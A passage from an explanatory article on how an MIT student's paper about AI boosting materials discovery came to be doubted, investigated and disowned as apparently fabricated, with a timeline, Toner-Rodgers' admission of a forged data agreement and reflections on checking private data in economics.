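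These were doubts about what the numbers meant and whether anyone could check them. A reader who distrusted the measure of novelty could question the value of 44% more materials and still assume that the laboratory existed and its scientists had made them. Palgrave seems to have assumed this. He ended a Twitter thread in late 2024 by calling the paper "fascinating" and marvelling that one student had apparently managed such a wide-ranging study at a major company.

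A few readers got closer to the real problem by questioning where the data came from. Mulvany asked which laboratory the paper described. An anonymous commenter in an online discussion of the paper wondered why a company with more than 1,000 materials scientists had given its data to an economics student, and pointed out that everybody had to take one man's word for the results.

A writer for the Good Science Project, a group that works on how science is funded and practised, also doubted the paper. In *Academic Culture and Fraud* (2025), which appeared two weeks after MIT's announcement, the writer recalled having publicly challenged the paper months earlier, after reading all of it, including the appendices. The writer questioned whether a first-year student could have found time to classify 3,000 sets of laboratory notes by hand, in several technical fields he didn't know. The writer also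 asked whether even Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist famous for enormous data projects, had ever done so much in a year without co-authors or assistants.

Other people told the writer in 2024 that even asking such questions breached etiquette because it hinted at fraud. Yet there was apparently a "significant whisper network" of people who also had doubts. This is a recollection from after the scandal, and nobody has said how many people were involved. But it helps explain why the press reported Palgrave's doubts about verification and not the more serious suspicion of fraud.

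### Elkan's email

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025 to raise questions about the paper's "academic integrity", according to Dugan and Lahart. The Wall Street Journal had profiled Toner-Rodgers a week earlier. Elkan had led machine-learning teams at Amazon and had been a managing director at Goldman Sachs.

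He had three reasons. The tool seemed too good for 2022, when the company had supposedly introduced it. The only American materials companies he knew of with so many scientists were 3M and Corning. And he couldn't see why a company inventing so many materials would keep quiet when, as he told the Journal, it "should be boasting about it."

The first reason was the strongest. Google DeepMind didn't publish GNoME's predictions until November 2023, and they covered only crystals. The paper described a tool that was already working in May 2022 on metals, polymers, glasses and biomaterials as well. The argument about boasting is weaker, since companies often hide what gives them an advantage. But this company was supposedly filing 39% more patents, and American patent applications normally become public after 18 months. It could not have kept many of its new materials secret for long. (Outsiders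 couldn't look the patents up, of course, without knowing the company's name.)

None of this proved the study false. Unlike the other doubters, Elkan wrote to two people who could ask Toner-Rodgers for evidence. They began to investigate, and in February they took the case to MIT's Committee on Discipline, which handles allegations against students.

### The 131 days before MIT's announcement

MIT made its announcement 131 days after Elkan's email. In the meantime, the paper's reputation kept growing.

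| Date in 2025 | Days since the email | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 0 | Elkan writes to Acemoglu and Autor |
| 10 January | 5 | Daniel publicises the two professors' praise on an MIT website |
| 14 January | 9 | The Atlantic releases its podcast episode with Toner-Rodgers |
| 31 January | 26 | Corning files a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com |
| Early February | About 30 | MIT begins a confidential review |
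| 5 March | 59 | Toner-Rodgers presents the paper at a Materials Research Society workshop |
| 27 March | 81 | The Congressional Research Service publishes its briefing |
| 1 April | 86 | Christine Lagarde cites the paper in Frankfurt |
| 30 April | 115 | Quanta publishes its article |
| 16 May | 131 | MIT disowns the paper |

The people who cited the paper in March and April could not have known that its two most famous admirers had already reported it. Toner-Rodgers' friends don't seem to have known either. Dugan and Lahart write that he stopped coming to classes around the time of the referral, but told some friends that he was interviewing with OpenAI, and was still talking about the paper's success at a party in April.

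MIT had good reasons to keep the review confidential. An accused student is entitled to a fair hearing, and a false accusation of fraud could end a career. If Acemoglu and Autor had publicly withdrawn their praise in February, everyone would have guessed why. But confidentiality also protected the paper, because for more than three months the public record contained their praise ("fantastic", "floored") and no criticism.

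The online workshop in March was about materials science and AI, so at least some of the audience probably knew the subject far better than the economists who had praised the paper. Dugan and Lahart mention no objection from anyone there.

### What MIT disclosed, and what Toner-Rodgers said

In its statement of 16 May, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It did not name Toner-Rodgers, but said the author was no longer at MIT. MIT understood that only authors could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, so it had told him to make the request, but he had not done so. MIT then wrote to arXiv itself, and also contacted the Quarterly Journal of Economics. ArXiv later removed the paper.

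MIT didn't say what the allegations were, what the committee had found, whether the laboratory or any of the data existed, or whether it had expelled Toner-Rodgers. Those details would settle most of the remaining questions. MIT came closest to a verdict when it said that contacting arXiv was a step it could take "to mitigate the effects of misconduct", which means it didn't regard the case as an honest mistake.

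In a WhatsApp message to other students in May, Toner-Rodgers said that he really had obtained data from a large materials company, and that when the company wanted to pull out he had faked a data-use agreement, which gives a researcher permission to use the data. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty" and said he should have abandoned the paper. He did not reply to the Journal's calls and messages.

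Toner-Rodgers' account is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. A forged permission would be a reason to withdraw the paper, but it wouldn't by itself cast doubt on the data's validity. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. Those denials don't rule out other companies. Shindel thought Dow and DuPont might also fit the paper's description of the company, though none of the four fitted it perfectly.

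The World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency that handled Corning's complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He never responded, and Corning won control of the address. Whoever registered it could have created email accounts that seemed to belong to Corning. Shindel guessed that Toner-Rodgers might have used it to send himself fake messages or to produce documents for his adviser, but nobody has published evidence that he did. His data could have come from Corning only if the company's denial is false, and if they came from another company, it is hard to see why he would have wanted to use Corning's name.

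Dugan and Lahart concluded that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have "invented the entire study". Shindel called the work "entirely fraudulent". He admitted that he would be embarrassed if a real laboratory turned out to have supplied data that Toner-Rodgers then manipulated, but he thought this quite unlikely.

### Were the warning signs obvious?

After MIT's announcement, many people said they could see the problems at a glance, and some were indeed obvious. Shindel asked why a company would run a randomised trial on its own staff and then give the results to a first-year student instead of publishing them itself. He found it implausible that hundreds of teams of similar size did similar work and tracked the same measures. He also thought the results were too clean, since nearly everything Toner-Rodgers tested came out clear and statistically significant. Even the layoffs at the end of the study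 fitted the theory. Nearly 10% of the scientists with the weakest judgment lost their jobs or were moved, compared with fewer than 2% of the others.

A patient reader could also have found mistakes in the arithmetic. In one appendix table, Toner-Rodgers gave an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.105, and marked it as significant at the 1% level. The estimate is only 1.86 times its standard error, and significance at that level normally requires a ratio of about 2.58. But honest researchers make mistakes in tables too, and a referee would probably just have asked him to correct it.

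Not everyone found the results too neat. Dugan and Lahart thought the reported findings, which suited neither Autor's optimism nor Acemoglu's pessimism, "resembled the messiness of real life". Whether the paper looked contrived or realistic could depend on whether the reader knew it was false.

Noticing other signs took some knowledge of materials science. Shindel knew that very few companies do large amounts of research on both biomaterials and metal alloys. He also saw problems with the paper's method of comparing the positions of atoms in crystals to measure how much each new material differed from known ones. Such comparisons are difficult even for specialists, and Toner-Rodgers hardly explained how he had made them. A new alloy and a new polymer also differ from their predecessors in quite different ways, so measuring both on one scale would take a sophisticated correction that he never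 mentioned.

Shindel wrote that the resulting graph looked "eerily similar" to one in a study of new drugs by Krieger and colleagues, which Toner-Rodgers had cited. The pattern might make sense for drugs, he wrote, but not for such a wide range of materials. He presented the resemblance as the closest thing to conclusive evidence, though it can't show that one graph was copied from the other.

He had similar objections to the paper's index of quality. Some properties, such as electrical conductivity, vary by many powers of ten, so a few extreme materials could distort the index. And companies often care less about such properties than about durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which are hard to reduce to a single number.

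After the announcement, Palgrave added that the kind of AI the paper described works mainly for simple crystals and could not have worked for glasses or biomaterials. He is an expert in the relevant field and had read the paper in 2024, when he was also surprised that a student had done so much alone. He didn't publicly suggest fraud then, which is good evidence that the signs were less obvious than they later seemed.

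Only people close to Toner-Rodgers had access to the last group of clues. Dugan and Lahart compared a draft from April 2024 with one from September. Between the two drafts, the number of teams of scientists at the company fell from 421 to 221, and AI's share of idea generation fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%.

Either change could have an innocent explanation. The two team numbers differ by a single digit, so one might be a typing error, and the share of ideas would change if Toner-Rodgers had reclassified the scientists' tasks. But the company had supposedly assigned the tool team by team, so the number of teams was a basic fact about the experiment. If both drafts covered 1,018 scientists, the average team grew from 2.4 people to 4.6. An adviser who noticed the new number could have asked to see the list of teams. Autor would not say whether he had seen the April draft, but told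 the Journal that "these are legitimate questions".

A rough calculation shows why so many sensible people could have doubts and say nothing. Suppose one student paper in 1,000 is invented, and warning signs like these are 20 times as common in invented papers as in genuine ones. A reader who notices them should then put the chance that the paper is invented at about 2%. That is far too low for a public accusation, but high enough to justify asking which company supplied the data. If people hear that question as an accusation, as the Good Science Project's writer found, most readers won't ask it.

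### Trust and checking

Economists had reasons to trust the paper. Many good studies use confidential company data that referees never see, and banning such studies would end much of the research on how workplaces use AI. Economics had also mostly escaped the scandals that had hit other fields. Economists were used to arguing about weak methods and data analyzed selectively to get a result, but Dugan and Lahart describe the falsification of an entire study as extraordinary.

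The Economist put more of the blame on how the profession rewards people. Its May article, *What the failure of a superstar student reveals about economics* (2025), argued that success in economics depends on "a few high-stakes events", as quoted in the blog post *Academics and the allurement of stardom* (2025). Universities judge candidates for their first academic jobs on a single paper, and give a lot of weight to the reputations of the candidates' advisers and departments. MIT students told Dugan and Lahart about similar pressure, and one said that some professors expected bigger work from students earlier than before.

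This pressure could explain why a student would exaggerate. It is less convincing as a reason to invent a whole company experiment, since very few students under the same pressure do that. The weight given to advisers explains more about the paper's reception, because readers who saw Acemoglu and Autor praise the paper could reasonably assume that somebody at MIT had checked where the data came from.

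Shindel believed that the paper would have passed peer review if it hadn't attracted so much attention, because an economics journal might not have noticed the problems with the materials science. He wanted arXiv to allow comments, so that a materials scientist could warn the economists who were discussing a paper. The Good Science Project wanted researchers to make a habit of asking where the data came from in every study that uses a private company's records, so that nobody feels singled out. Its writer compared this to a bank asking a homebuyer where the deposit came from, and opposed any new bureaucracy.

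But asking the author isn't enough if he is willing to lie. By his own account, Toner-Rodgers had a fake data-use agreement to show anyone who asked.

MIT's economics professors have since discussed stricter standards for students' papers, including scrutiny of the raw data, and students have been making extra efforts to show that their work is genuine. "In the future, of course, people will become more paranoid in economics," Acemoglu told the Journal. Checking raw data would make such deception much harder, because inventing 1.6 million consistent entries in scientists' activity logs takes far more work than inventing a table of results, but somebody could still do it, perhaps with AI's help. The surest check is for an adviser to ask the company directly, using contact details that didn't come from the student.
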